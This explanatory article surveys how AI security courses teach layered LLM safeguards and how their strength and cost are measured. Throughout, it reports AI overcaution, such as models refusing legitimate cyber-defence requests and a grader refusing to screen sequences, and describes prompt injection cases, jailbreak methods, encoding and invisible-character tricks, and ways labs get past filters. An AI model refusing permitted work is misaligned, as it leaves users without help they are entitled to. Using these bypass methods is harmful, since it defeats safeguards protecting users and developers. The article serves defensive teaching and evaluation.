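# Input filtering, output classifiers and layered safeguards: the defences taught in AI security courses

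## What security courses teach about defending AI systems

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text and adding it to what came before. Developers build chatbots, tutoring tools, coding assistants and other products around LLMs, often by sending text to a model that another company runs. The companies that make the models train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. This training fails often enough that developers add their own protections, and security courses now teach them how. Universities cover the subject in general computer security classes, while commercial training firms sell whole courses on it.

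A safeguard, or layer, is any check or limit that a developer places around a model. Nearly every course recommends combining several into a stack. Security engineers call this approach defence in depth and have long used it on ordinary networks, where a firewall, a login system and a monitoring service back one another up.

### The path of a request

GWU's *Securing an AI Application* (2026), a slide deck from a George Washington University institute for cybersecurity teachers, uses a quiz assistant that gives students homework hints as one running example. When a student asks how to solve part 3 of an assignment, the application adds the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions (here, to follow the instructor's policy and never give the final answer). It also searches the course readings and adds the relevant passages, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation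 (RAG), and may add earlier turns of the conversation. The model then replies to the combined text. The application checks that the reply is in the expected form, a hint with references. It then shows the hint to the student, updates a count of hints and sometimes alerts the instructor. It includes parts of the exchange in the next prompt as memory.

A check can sit at five places along this path:

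- **On the prompt.** An input filter reads the prompt before the model answers and may block it. GWU suggests a cap on the length of questions and the rejection of obviously encoded text. Input hardening rewrites or wraps the prompt so that the model is less likely to obey a hostile part of it, for example by labelling the retrieved readings as data.
- **Inside the model.** Developers can train the model itself to resist attacks. They can also attach a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.
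- **On the response.** An output classifier reads the response, during or after generation, and may stop it. Ordinary code can help here too: GWU's quiz assistant rejects a hint that cites a passage the search never retrieved.
- **On an action.** If the model's output can change a grade or send a message, the software can require a person's approval.
- **On the account.** The application can limit how many requests each student sends. Popa (2026), in *AI Security Lecture 1*, part of Berkeley's computer security class CS161, adds the option of restricting an account after its prompts have triggered a classifier a few times.

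The classifier in such a check is often a guard model, a separate language model that developers train or instruct to judge prompts or responses against a written policy. Students of TCM Security's *Securing AI Applications*, a five-hour commercial course, install one called Llama Guard. Popa describes another design, in which a smaller version of the protected model, half or a quarter of its size, is told to look for attacks.

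### Why the model cannot separate instructions from data

The student's question, the retrieved readings and the developer's instructions all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that it reads and writes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the text can never run as a command. David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. If a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one applicant has hidden a sentence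 in a CV telling the model to approve it, the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's sentence are both text that affects the prediction.

Ho and Cash (2026), in *AI/ML & Security + Course Wrap-up*, a University of Chicago lecture, point out that models learn to follow instructions from examples that mix instructions and data in the same input, so they never learn to tell the two apart. They describe StruQ, a method that retrains a model on inputs with separate fields for instructions and data. StruQ defends against many attacks, but a free-form chatbot cannot easily use such fields. More sophisticated attacks also still get through, because the model learns only a probabilistic distinction between instructions and data.

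Model providers mark boundaries inside the sequence with role tags, which label each part as system instructions, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning, and they train models to give some roles more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on these tags. They trained probes on identical web text inside different tags, so the classes differed only in their tags. In a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model, the probes classified the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with everything inside user tags, so the style of the text outweighed its label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they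 measured the most.

Labels therefore help but don't solve the problem. *Safety & Guardrails*, a lesson in an online course on building LLM applications, is more optimistic and presents delimiters such as XML tags as the counterpart of parameterised queries. The comparison fails because a parameterised query makes one kind of attack impossible, whereas a delimiter only makes an attack less likely to work. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise treats delimiters and role labels as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. GWU teaches students a useful distinction between policy privilege and semantic privilege. Policy privilege is authority enforced by program code, which engineers can test and debug, as when a bank's software denies a request from anyone but an administrator. Semantic privilege is authority that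 the model infers from wording, so text can obtain it merely by sounding authorised.

### Misuse, injection and leakage

In misuse, the attacker is a user who wants help with something harmful, such as fraud, a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful questions in a domain, so the attacker doesn't have to start again with each question. Popa cites one that Zou, Wang, Kolter and Fredrikson found by automated search in 2023, and concludes that a model's safety training is "statistical and not guaranteed".

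In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in text that the model will process, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The user is honest, and often the victim. GWU's second running example is an assistant that summarises security alerts for analysts. A forged support ticket contains an instruction to rate an alert as harmless, and the summary plays down a real incident. If the assistant can also use tools, injected text can trigger an action, such as cutting a computer off from the network. GWU and Popa both call this indirect injection, and use "direct injection" for cases where the user types the hostile instruction. For a defender, the direct form is closer to misuse, since the user is the one to stop.

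Leakage is the disclosure of private data to someone who should not have it. It may be caused by an attacker, a badly configured search or a debugging log that too many people can open. GWU lists four routes: the system prompt, the conversation memory, the model's output and the logs. Ho and Cash concentrate on a fifth, the training data. Models memorise some of their training text, and larger models memorise more. An outsider can sometimes recover passages just by asking questions.

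These threats show up in different places, so a safeguard against one can miss another. A question about nerve agents looks suspicious in the prompt, and a useful answer looks suspicious in the response. With an injection, the user's own words are harmless and the malicious text is in a document. A filter for dangerous content would not flag a leaked answer key, because it reads like any other homework help and the harm depends on who is reading it.

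### Six defence units compared

GWU and Berkeley teach the subject inside broader programmes on cybersecurity. Aalto University's *Defending LLM Systems* is a short online chapter. The other three come from commercial providers. TCM Security pairs its course with one on hacking AI, and students build a defence for each category of attack they practised in the hacking course. *AI Defense*, by vautia and PandaSt0rm, is the defensive module of a long course on attacking AI at Hack The Box Academy, a training site for hackers. *AI Security Principles and Practices*, by Misenar, is a three-day course with five labs and more than 125 tasks, offered by SANS, a large provider of professional security training.

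| Course | Layers, in the order of the syllabus | Practical work |
|---|---|---|
| GWU | Input filtering and rate limits; prompt structure; control of retrieved text; output validation; limits on access and tools | Attack a weak study assistant, then explain the causes and defences |
| Popa (Berkeley) | Model training; classifiers; AI critics; policy enforcement, with human approval; minimal privileges | Questions for discussion during lectures |
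| Aalto University | Trust boundaries; narrow permissions; validation of tool requests; separation of instructions from retrieved text; output validation; logging | Short exercises, including the review of proposed defences |
| vautia and PandaSt0rm (Hack The Box) | Adversarial training; adversarial tuning; guardrails | Exercises on each technique and a final skills assessment |
| TCM Security | Model settings; system prompt; pattern filters and a guard model; rate limits; output judge and removal of personal data; access controls | Harden a vulnerable company chatbot, testing along the way |
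| Misenar (SANS) | System prompt; keyword filter; output filter; detection by a language model; controls on retrieval and tools | Attack one layer at a time, then configure defences |

All six teach defence in several layers. Aalto University warns that no "perfect prompt-only defense" exists, and GWU tells students that input filtering is the cheapest layer and removes only the easy attempts. Hack The Box's *Master AI Privacy and Defense with two new Academy modules* lists combining model-level and application-level safeguards as a learning outcome. Popa says that attacks outnumber defences and that the defences "are often too weak", and Ho and Cash call the state of defences "very poor". So the instructors recommend several layers because they expect each one to fail.

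In Misenar's prompt injection lab, students override a weak system prompt, then get past a keyword filter, a filter that scans replies for sensitive patterns, and a language model that judges intent. A last set of challenges again isolates a single layer in each task. This is convincing evidence that each layer can fail alone, but it doesn't measure how much protection the layers give together. In GWU's *AI Application Security Lab Design Studio* (2026), participants attack a study assistant whose documents contain fake secrets, which make leaks easy to recognise. They try to extract protected text directly, get around the instructions in the prompt and abuse the document search. Analysis of root causes and defences earns the largest share of the marks, 25 of 100. TCM Security comes closest to having students build a complete set of layered defences. They record the chatbot's initial behaviour,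 add safeguards, test the system prompt, input controls and output controls in turn, and finish with Garak, an automated scanner that sends a model batches of attack prompts.

The courses differ more in the order they teach the layers than in which layers they teach. Aalto University starts with the boundaries between trusted and untrusted text, then turns to limits on what the system can do. If a tool needs a database, the developer should give it a separate database user with only the permissions it needs, which makes many of the model's failures less dangerous. TCM Security covers access controls only after the filters and the output judge. Popa begins with the model's training and says that defences inside the model are not currently enough. vautia and PandaSt0rm also start with training. They cover adversarial training, which exposes a model to hostile examples so that similar ones fail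 later, and adversarial tuning, which refines the model's behaviour as attacks change. A developer who rents access to someone else's model can rarely do either. GWU excludes the model and its training from its definition of an AI application, and teaches only what the surrounding software can control.

The instructors also disagree about what a guardrail is. GWU uses the word for instructions in the prompt that ask the model to refuse certain requests or keep a secret. It distinguishes guardrails from containment, which limits what the model can reach. GWU's *Securing AI Systems*, a summary of the same session, says containment "changes what the model can see, retrieve, or call". In the answer key example, a guardrail tells the model to keep the key secret, but the key still enters the prompt, and a student with a good enough story may talk the model into revealing it. Containment removes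 the key from the search results, so the model can't reveal it. For vautia and PandaSt0rm, guardrails are safeguards in the application that set "consistent boundaries for safe operation". Ho and Cash also count restrictions on the system's permissions as system guardrails, which makes containment one kind of guardrail. A product that "has guardrails" could therefore have a sentence in a prompt, a classifier or a real limit on access. GWU's narrower usage is safer to teach because it separates a request to the model from a restriction on it.

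The courses also differ on what should happen when a classifier raises an alarm. The simplest response is to refuse, which Popa calls punting, but this annoys legitimate users when the alarm is false. For prompt injection, Popa's alternative is to steer the model. The software adds a warning that the text contains an injected instruction, and the model ignores that instruction and answers the user's original question. In one version, a probe in the middle of the model detects the injection and adjusts the activations directly, at less than 0.1% of the cost. For uncertain cases, GWU and Aalto University prefer to bring in a person.

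Longer and more advanced courses put less emphasis on filters. *GenAI and LLM Application Security*, AbuGharbia's five-day SANS course, devotes most of its 20 labs to agents, the connections between models and tools, and the infrastructure for training and deploying models. Only one lab is named for safe use and moderation. A two-day Caltech programme spends its first day on attacks. On the second, students set up content moderation, secure a document search and require human approval before an agent uses its tools.

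### Claims that measurement can test

The courses commonly advise layering defences on the grounds that each layer catches what the last one missed. Aalto University writes that each layer "narrows the space where a bad model decision can cause harm", and GWU that "each layer fails differently". This is true only to the extent that different attacks get past different layers, which is doubtful for some of the stacks taught. The sample code in *Safety & Guardrails* sends both the user's message and the model's reply to the same moderation service, so a subject that the service fails to recognise could pass both checks. In TCM Security's stack, the chatbot, the guard model and the output judge are all language models, so they may be weak against the same wordings. GWU's layers have less in common, since neither its size limit nor its partition between documents for students and documents for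 instructors depends on how a model interprets a sentence.

The other claim is that output checks are the last line of defence. *Safety & Guardrails* rates the effectiveness of output filtering as "High" because it works "regardless of input bypass", but offers no measurements. The reasoning is plausible for misuse. However cleverly someone disguises a request for a weapon recipe, a useful reply has to contain the recipe, and a classifier can look for it there. The reasoning is less plausible for leakage, since Misenar's students learn to extract protected data despite a filter that scans the replies. And when an injected instruction makes an agent send an email, the damage may be done before the user sees any reply. An output check can be the last line of defence only if the harm appears in the response in a form that the check can detect.

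## How the strength and cost of a safeguard are measured

Researchers can get very different results for the same safeguard depending on how they measure it. They usually express strength as the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which an attacker obtains the harmful response. A goal is one thing that the attacker wants, such as a guide to building a phishing website, and testers usually count it once, however many prompts it took. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the name misleading because it suggests a share of attacks rather than a share of goals. The main measure of cost to users is the false refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that a system blocks or refuses.

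### Thresholds and false alarms

Most classifiers produce a score, for instance between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the software blocks the text. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more legitimate text, so reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better classifier.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and flags 0.1% of the rest. That makes 95 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so the classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is only about 9%. The table compares this example with two other thresholds, using invented but plausible figures.

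| Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmful exchanges missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| Middle (the example) | 95 | 5 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| High | 70 | 30 | about 100 | 41% |

Precision is low here because harmful exchanges are so rare. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor language models, gives the general formula:

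precision = πS / (πS + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the base rate, the share of all exchanges that are harmful. S is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier catches, and F is the share of harmless ones that it flags. If half the exchanges in a test set are harmful, the classifier in the example has a precision of 99.9%. A developer who saw only that figure would greatly overestimate the classifier's precision after launch, when a much smaller share of exchanges is harmful.

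The area under the ROC curve, a common summary score, can hide low precision when attacks are rare. It is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes that summaries of this kind don't change with the base rate, while precision does. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example from voice-scam defence in which one call in 1,000 is an attack and the defence stops 90% of attacks. If it interrupts 1% of honest calls, its precision is 8.3%. Interrupting only 0.1% of them raises precision to 47.4%. Operators rarely know their true base rate, so the paper recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible ones.

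Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, point out that a detector can rank attacks above ordinary prompts on average and still score many of them below the threshold that a cautious operator needs. The more useful figure is the share of attacks it catches at a false alarm rate the operator can accept.

The acceptable rate of false positives depends on what happens after a flag. In the example, refusing 1,000 legitimate exchanges in a million may be tolerable, but suspending the accounts behind them would not be. If each flag goes to a human reviewer, reviewers must read about 1,095 exchanges to find 95 harmful ones. That effort may be justified when the harm is a chemical weapon, but not when it is a rude joke.

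### Fixed prompts and attackers who adapt

In a static evaluation, testers send a fixed set of attack prompts, usually once each, and count the successes. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker revises each attempt to suit the defence. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, ran both on the same defences. The static test used 300 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. In the adaptive test, a second language model acted as the attacker. It wrote a prompt, read the defended model's reply and a grader's verdict on it, and tried again, up to ten times per goal. Attack success was 8 to 40 percentage points higher in the adaptive test than in the static one, depending on the model and the defence.

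Computer security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows how a defence works. Testing with a fixed set of attack prompts doesn't meet this assumption, because the prompts predate the defence and were often written for older models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

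Static tests are still useful for checking that an update hasn't made a product worse, since they are easy to run and repeat. A high attack success rate on a static test suggests that the defence is poor, but a low rate is only weak evidence of safety because the test covers a fixed set of attacks. Even a test with adaptive attacks gives only a lower limit on how often attackers can succeed, since more skilled or patient attackers might do better.

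The measured strength of a safeguard also depends on the number of turns in a conversation. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with longer conversations, and that the two tests ranked the models differently. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a fairly high attack success rate on single prompts, 34.1%, but the lowest of all the models in longer conversations, 7.9%.

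### What repeated attempts add

Most chatbots choose each token partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

An attack with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance, which grows to about 60% over 90 attempts without the attack improving.

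Some published comparisons of jailbreak methods are unfair because the methods were given different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods and sent them, unaltered, to the model Llama 2 7B Chat. They drew 50 replies to each request at a setting that makes the output highly random, and counted a request as successful if at least one reply was graded a success. By that measure, 83% of the requests succeeded. The earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with one reply each, and 88% for its best jailbreak method with about 50 attempts. The graders differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of that method's apparent advantage could have come from the extra attempts.

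The formula fails when p changes from one attempt to the next. An attacker who learns from each refusal raises p. A service that restricts accounts after a few flags, as Popa suggests, may stop the attempts early. If the model always picks the most likely token, sending the same prompt again doesn't improve the attacker's chances.

The formula also fails when testers use an average success rate for p. If requests differ in difficulty, it overstates how fast success grows with repeated attempts. Suppose the average over 100 requests is 5%. If every request has a 5% chance per attempt, about 40 will succeed within ten attempts. But if five requests always succeed and the other 95 never do, the total stays at five however often the attacker tries.

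Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single p with a distribution. They send each request a limited number of times, estimate how the success probabilities vary across requests, and fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For large N, the attack success rate is then approximately:

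1 − C × N^(−α)

The constants C and α come from the fitted curve. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of success, so the rate climbs slowly. If α is 0.4, doubling the number of attempts cuts the share of requests that still fail by about a quarter. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that rankings can reverse as attempts increase. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. A comparison of two attacks or two defences therefore holds only for the number of attempts tested.

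### Expert hours and vulnerabilities per thousand queries

For the gravest kinds of misuse, developers worry more about a universal jailbreak than a single leaked answer. They employ red-teamers, people who attack a system with its owner's permission, and record how long the red-teamers take to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses this measure. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. According to Computer Weekly, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

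The time needed to jailbreak a model varies with the type of misuse, so a single figure can't describe the whole model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of AISI's red team says that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. Developers had concentrated their safeguards on a narrow set of dangers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

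The hours needed to find an attack also depend on the attacker's skill and tools, and they measure only the effort of discovery. Someone who gets a finished method from a friend or a forum skips almost all of that effort. The measure is therefore most informative when the developer can also spot a new method in use and block it quickly.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, measures a safeguard's strength by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per red-teaming query. Counting per query allows for some systems being tested more than others. The red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of them. An answer counts as detailed if it covers at least half as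 many items on a grading list as an unprotected model's answer does.

One system had two such vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, or about 0.009 per thousand. The count is so small that one more discovery would have raised the rate by half. Queries also vary in quality, and a dozen clever prompts test a system more than a thousand careless ones. For another system in the paper, participants in the paid testing programme found no jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

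### Errors made by automated graders

Large tests produce too many replies for people to read, so researchers use software to decide which attacks succeeded. The crudest method searches for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every reply without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues compared this method with a language model that judged whether each reply was specific and convincing. For an attack based on translation, the success rate was 96.0% according to the phrase search and 2.7% according to the language model. The researchers read one model's replies and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English, without refusing it or providing harmful information.

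Language models make errors when they grade replies. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight models the same 900 replies and the same written instructions. The models classed between 1.0% and 24.8% of the replies as compliant. On a second set of 900, one grader found no compliant replies but still agreed with the reference grader on 78% of the replies, because most were plain refusals that were easy to recognise. The smaller graders often labelled a harmful answer as evasive when it was presented as a story or a historical account, so a developer relying on such a grader could conclude that a failed defence had worked.

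Bin Safi recommends publishing how many replies the grader put in each class, since a zero beside hundreds of "evasive" labels is an obvious warning. Human annotators who read samples from the two sets estimated compliance at 27% and 28%, while the reference grader's figures for the same replies were about 17% and 15%. The samples were small, but they suggest that even a fairly capable grader can miss many successes.

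Chouldechova and colleagues show how these errors carry through to the final figure. If a is the true attack success rate, the expected measured rate is:

measured rate = T × a + F × (1 − a)

T is the share of successful attacks that the grader recognises, and F is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems. If the grader has a T of 90% and an F of 30% on the first system's replies, it reports a success rate of 60%. If it has a T of 76% and an F of 16% on the second's, it reports 46%. The second system looks considerably safer, even though the two are equally safe and the grader classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly.

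The grader's false positive rate, F, matters most when a defence is strong. If no attack works, the measured success rate equals F. Repeated attempts make the error larger. A grader that wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks has a 63% chance of making that mistake at least once across 100 independent replies to the same request. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to avoid this problem.

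A grader may also refuse to grade. The closest evidence comes from *BioFirewall* (2026), which reports tests of language models as screeners of genetic sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to screen 76% of the toxin sequences and 7% of the harmless ones. The share of toxins it appeared to catch differed by a factor of about ten depending on whether those refusals were left out or counted as alarms. If a grader of jailbreaks behaved in the same way, most of the replies it refused to judge would come from successful attacks, and leaving them out would make the defence look stronger than it was. Researchers should therefore report how many replies the grader refused to judge and how they counted them.

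### Why strength and cost belong together

A system that refuses every request is useless, but its attack success rate is zero. A test that contains only harmful requests can't detect this problem, though it would be easy to notice in a product. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent four models harmful and harmless requests in an unusual character encoding. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of both kinds, while Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones. Llama would look slightly safer if only the harmful requests were counted. In plain text it had refused only 10% of the harmless requests, so under the encoding it had stopped distinguishing between the two kinds.

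In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recorded each defence's robustness together with its reported loss of usefulness. They listed each attack result with the target model, the grader, the attacker's access and the number of attempts, and drew only narrower conclusions from studies that omitted these details. A buyer learns very little from a course or vendor that rates a filter as highly effective without giving any of them.

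The measured false refusal rate depends heavily on which legitimate requests the testers choose. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts written to resemble harmful ones, and 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording. Testers use the safe prompts to measure false refusals, and the unsafe ones to check that a model hasn't achieved a low rate by answering everything. The two undefended models that Bayoumi and colleagues tested refused 8% to 10% of the safe prompts, far more than they would refuse in ordinary use, because the prompts are designed to provoke mistakes. OR-Bench is another widely used test of this kind. Both tests are useful for comparing safeguards, but they don't predict how many customers will have legitimate requests refused.

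WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, is closer to ordinary use. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of it. On Anthropic's own traffic, their final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, while an earlier system had refused 0.38%. Nobody had labelled this traffic as harmful or harmless, so some of those flags may have been correct.

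A low average refusal rate can also hide frequent refusals for a small group of users, such as the security staff who most need the help. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, in which every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent prompts without such words.

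Sets of harmful requests need similar care. Bayoumi and colleagues tried two well-known sets but rejected them because undefended models already refused almost every request, leaving little for a defence to improve. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some of the 160 supposedly harmful requests they reused were innocent, including one for tips on using adult dating apps, so a model that answered them helpfully would have scored as unsafe.

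Zhang and colleagues also found no mention of encoded or disguised text in the XSTest and OR-Bench papers. A filter that rejects all encoded text, as GWU suggests, could therefore score perfectly on both sets and still block every legitimate user who pastes in an encoded file.

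## Filtering and rewriting the prompt

Developers can run several checks on a prompt without training a safety classifier, such as a filter that rejects encoded text. The simplest checks take a few lines of ordinary code, while those that need the most compute run the protected model ten times or more for each request. Researchers proposed several of the more compute-intensive methods in 2023 and 2024, in response to the automated search that Zou and colleagues had published. That search finds an adversarial suffix, a string of apparently meaningless characters that makes a model answer a harmful request when placed after the request in the prompt.

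### Pattern rules and length limits

A pattern rule blocks or flags any prompt that contains a certain sequence of characters. Developers usually write such rules as regular expressions, a notation that lets one rule cover several spellings of a phrase. A deny-list names text to reject, and an allow-list names the only text to accept. ApXML, an online course provider, recommends strict validation for structured fields and deny-lists for free text. A date field can be limited to digits and hyphens, but nobody can list every acceptable question to a chatbot.

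Rules run almost instantly, and a developer can see why a rule blocked a prompt. They catch attacks copied word for word from the internet. But a rule matches a text's wording and ignores its meaning, so an attacker can get past it by rewording a known phrase, while a teacher who quotes the phrase to ask what it means is blocked. ApXML warns that new attacks bypass an outdated deny-list, so someone has to keep extending it. According to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, the National Cyber Security Centre also advises developers to be wary of blocking phrases. TCM Security teaches pattern-based filtering immediately before classifiers, which is a sensible order if students learn that a pattern filter is a weak classifier.

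Length limits are cruder still. Salesforce's *Validate User-Controlled Data Added to a Prompt*, a guide for developers, recommends them because some jailbreaks need a long description of an invented persona or a simulated environment. A limit also caps the cost of each request. It doesn't stop short harmful questions, and it is impractical when users need to paste in contracts or source code. It suits GWU's quiz assistant because homework questions are short.

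### Normalising the text

Computers store each character as a number defined by the Unicode standard. Some characters with different numbers look identical, such as the Latin and Cyrillic letters "a", and others are invisible. A rule that searches for a word can miss it if one letter comes from another alphabet, although the model may still process it as the intended word. Normalisation converts text to a standard form before the other checks run.

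Security tools often use NFKC, one of Unicode's four normalisation forms, which replaces stylistic variants with plain characters. For example, it turns a wide "A" from a Japanese font into an ordinary one. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because it erases distinctions that can matter, such as the one between 2⁵ and 25. NFKC also doesn't convert the Cyrillic "a" to the Latin "a", because Unicode treats them as different letters, so developers need a separate table of look-alikes. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) is the official standard for detecting these security problems.

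*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, describes a complete clean-up in which software replaces look-alike characters using a table, converts curly quotation marks and long dashes to plain ones, removes accents, deletes every invisible formatting character and collapses repeated spaces. The paper also found that developers should clean only the text that the finished classifier reads, because cleaning the training text removes the disguised examples from which the classifier learns.

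*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested a similar clean-up on text with invisible characters inserted. The clean-up restored 97% of the documents byte for byte. With the characters present, one detector wrongly labelled 98.5% of human-written documents as AI-written, and after the clean-up it mislabelled 1.0%. The test used detectors of AI-written text, but the clean-up runs before the detector, so it should help an input filter in the same way.

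Cleaning up a prompt too thoroughly harms legitimate users. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) points out that some Indian scripts and many emoji depend on invisible joining characters, and recommends removing only the sequences that attackers use to hide text. Removing all accents would also damage French and Vietnamese text. A developer can avoid most of this harm by applying the thorough clean-up to a copy that only the filter uses, and a gentler one to the text that goes to the model.

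Normalisation does not decode encoded text. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on AI agents that make payments, reports that its input scanner caught look-alikes, invisible characters and wide letters. The scanner missed instructions in Base64, a common way of writing files as letters and digits, and text encoded for use in web addresses. It caught only some instructions that were split across several fields. The paper recommends adding decoders. Since an attacker can encode a text more than once, the software would have to decode repeatedly until nothing changes and scan the result each time. The paper did not test its scanner on text encoded more than once.

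A private cipher has no standard decoder, but a filter can still detect that the text is unusual. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) does this by measuring characters per token. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, has single tokens for common words but breaks unfamiliar strings into small pieces, so encoded text has fewer characters per token. In the paper's example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in English (4.8 characters per token) and 294 in a simple cipher (2.1). For four tokenisers, the paper reports thresholds between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, which separated ordinary prompts from each of five encodings with at least 99.1% accuracy. By moving a five-token window along a prompt, the filter can also find an encoded fragment in the middle of ordinary text.

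That accuracy would be hard to match in a product. All the ordinary prompts were in English, and the dataset had about five encoded prompts for each ordinary one, whereas most services receive few encoded prompts. Chinese and Arabic text, like encoded text, has few characters per token, so Zychlinski and Kainan added a second tokeniser to recognise those languages.

### Delimiters and safety reminders

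Input hardening adds instructions about how the model should treat the prompt. Against misuse, the usual form is a self-reminder, a passage in the system prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests however the user presents them. Against prompt injection, developers can mark the untrusted text. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, described three ways of doing this at Microsoft:

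- **Delimiting** puts a marker before and after a document and tells the model to obey nothing in between.
- **Datamarking** replaces every space in the document with a rare character, so that the mark runs through the whole text.
- **Encoding** converts the document to Base64 and asks the model to decode it while ignoring any instructions inside.

Hines and colleagues tested these on older GPT models with 1,000 synthetic documents. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, an instruction to ignore embedded commands made almost no difference by itself. Delimiters cut the attack success rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it from roughly 50% to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5-Turbo noticeably worse at its tasks, so the researchers recommended it only for more capable models such as GPT-4. They advised against relying on delimiters, because an attacker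 who learns the marker can insert a false one. If an application uses encoding and also filters for encoded text, the filter has to run before the encoding step, or it will block the application's own documents.

The test was easy because every document contained a variation on a single attack, which asked the model to reply with a particular keyword, and no attacker adapted to the defence. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined a Google DeepMind version that inserts a special token every eight characters. They found that it works mainly by breaking up the tokens of the hostile instruction, so they expect it to be weaker in Chinese or Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word. The insertions roughly double the number of tokens in the untrusted text, which added 100 to 200 tokens to a typical prompt.

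The position of a reminder can matter as much as its wording. Shi and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a short reminder that described injection attacks and included instructions for handling untrusted text. With the reminder in the system prompt, attacks succeeded 98.2% of the time, about the same as with no defence. With the reminder after the retrieved email, they succeeded 63.4% of the time. Adding one example of an attack and the correct response lowered the figure to 19.8%. Placing material after the email also made the model's summaries of harmless emails worse.

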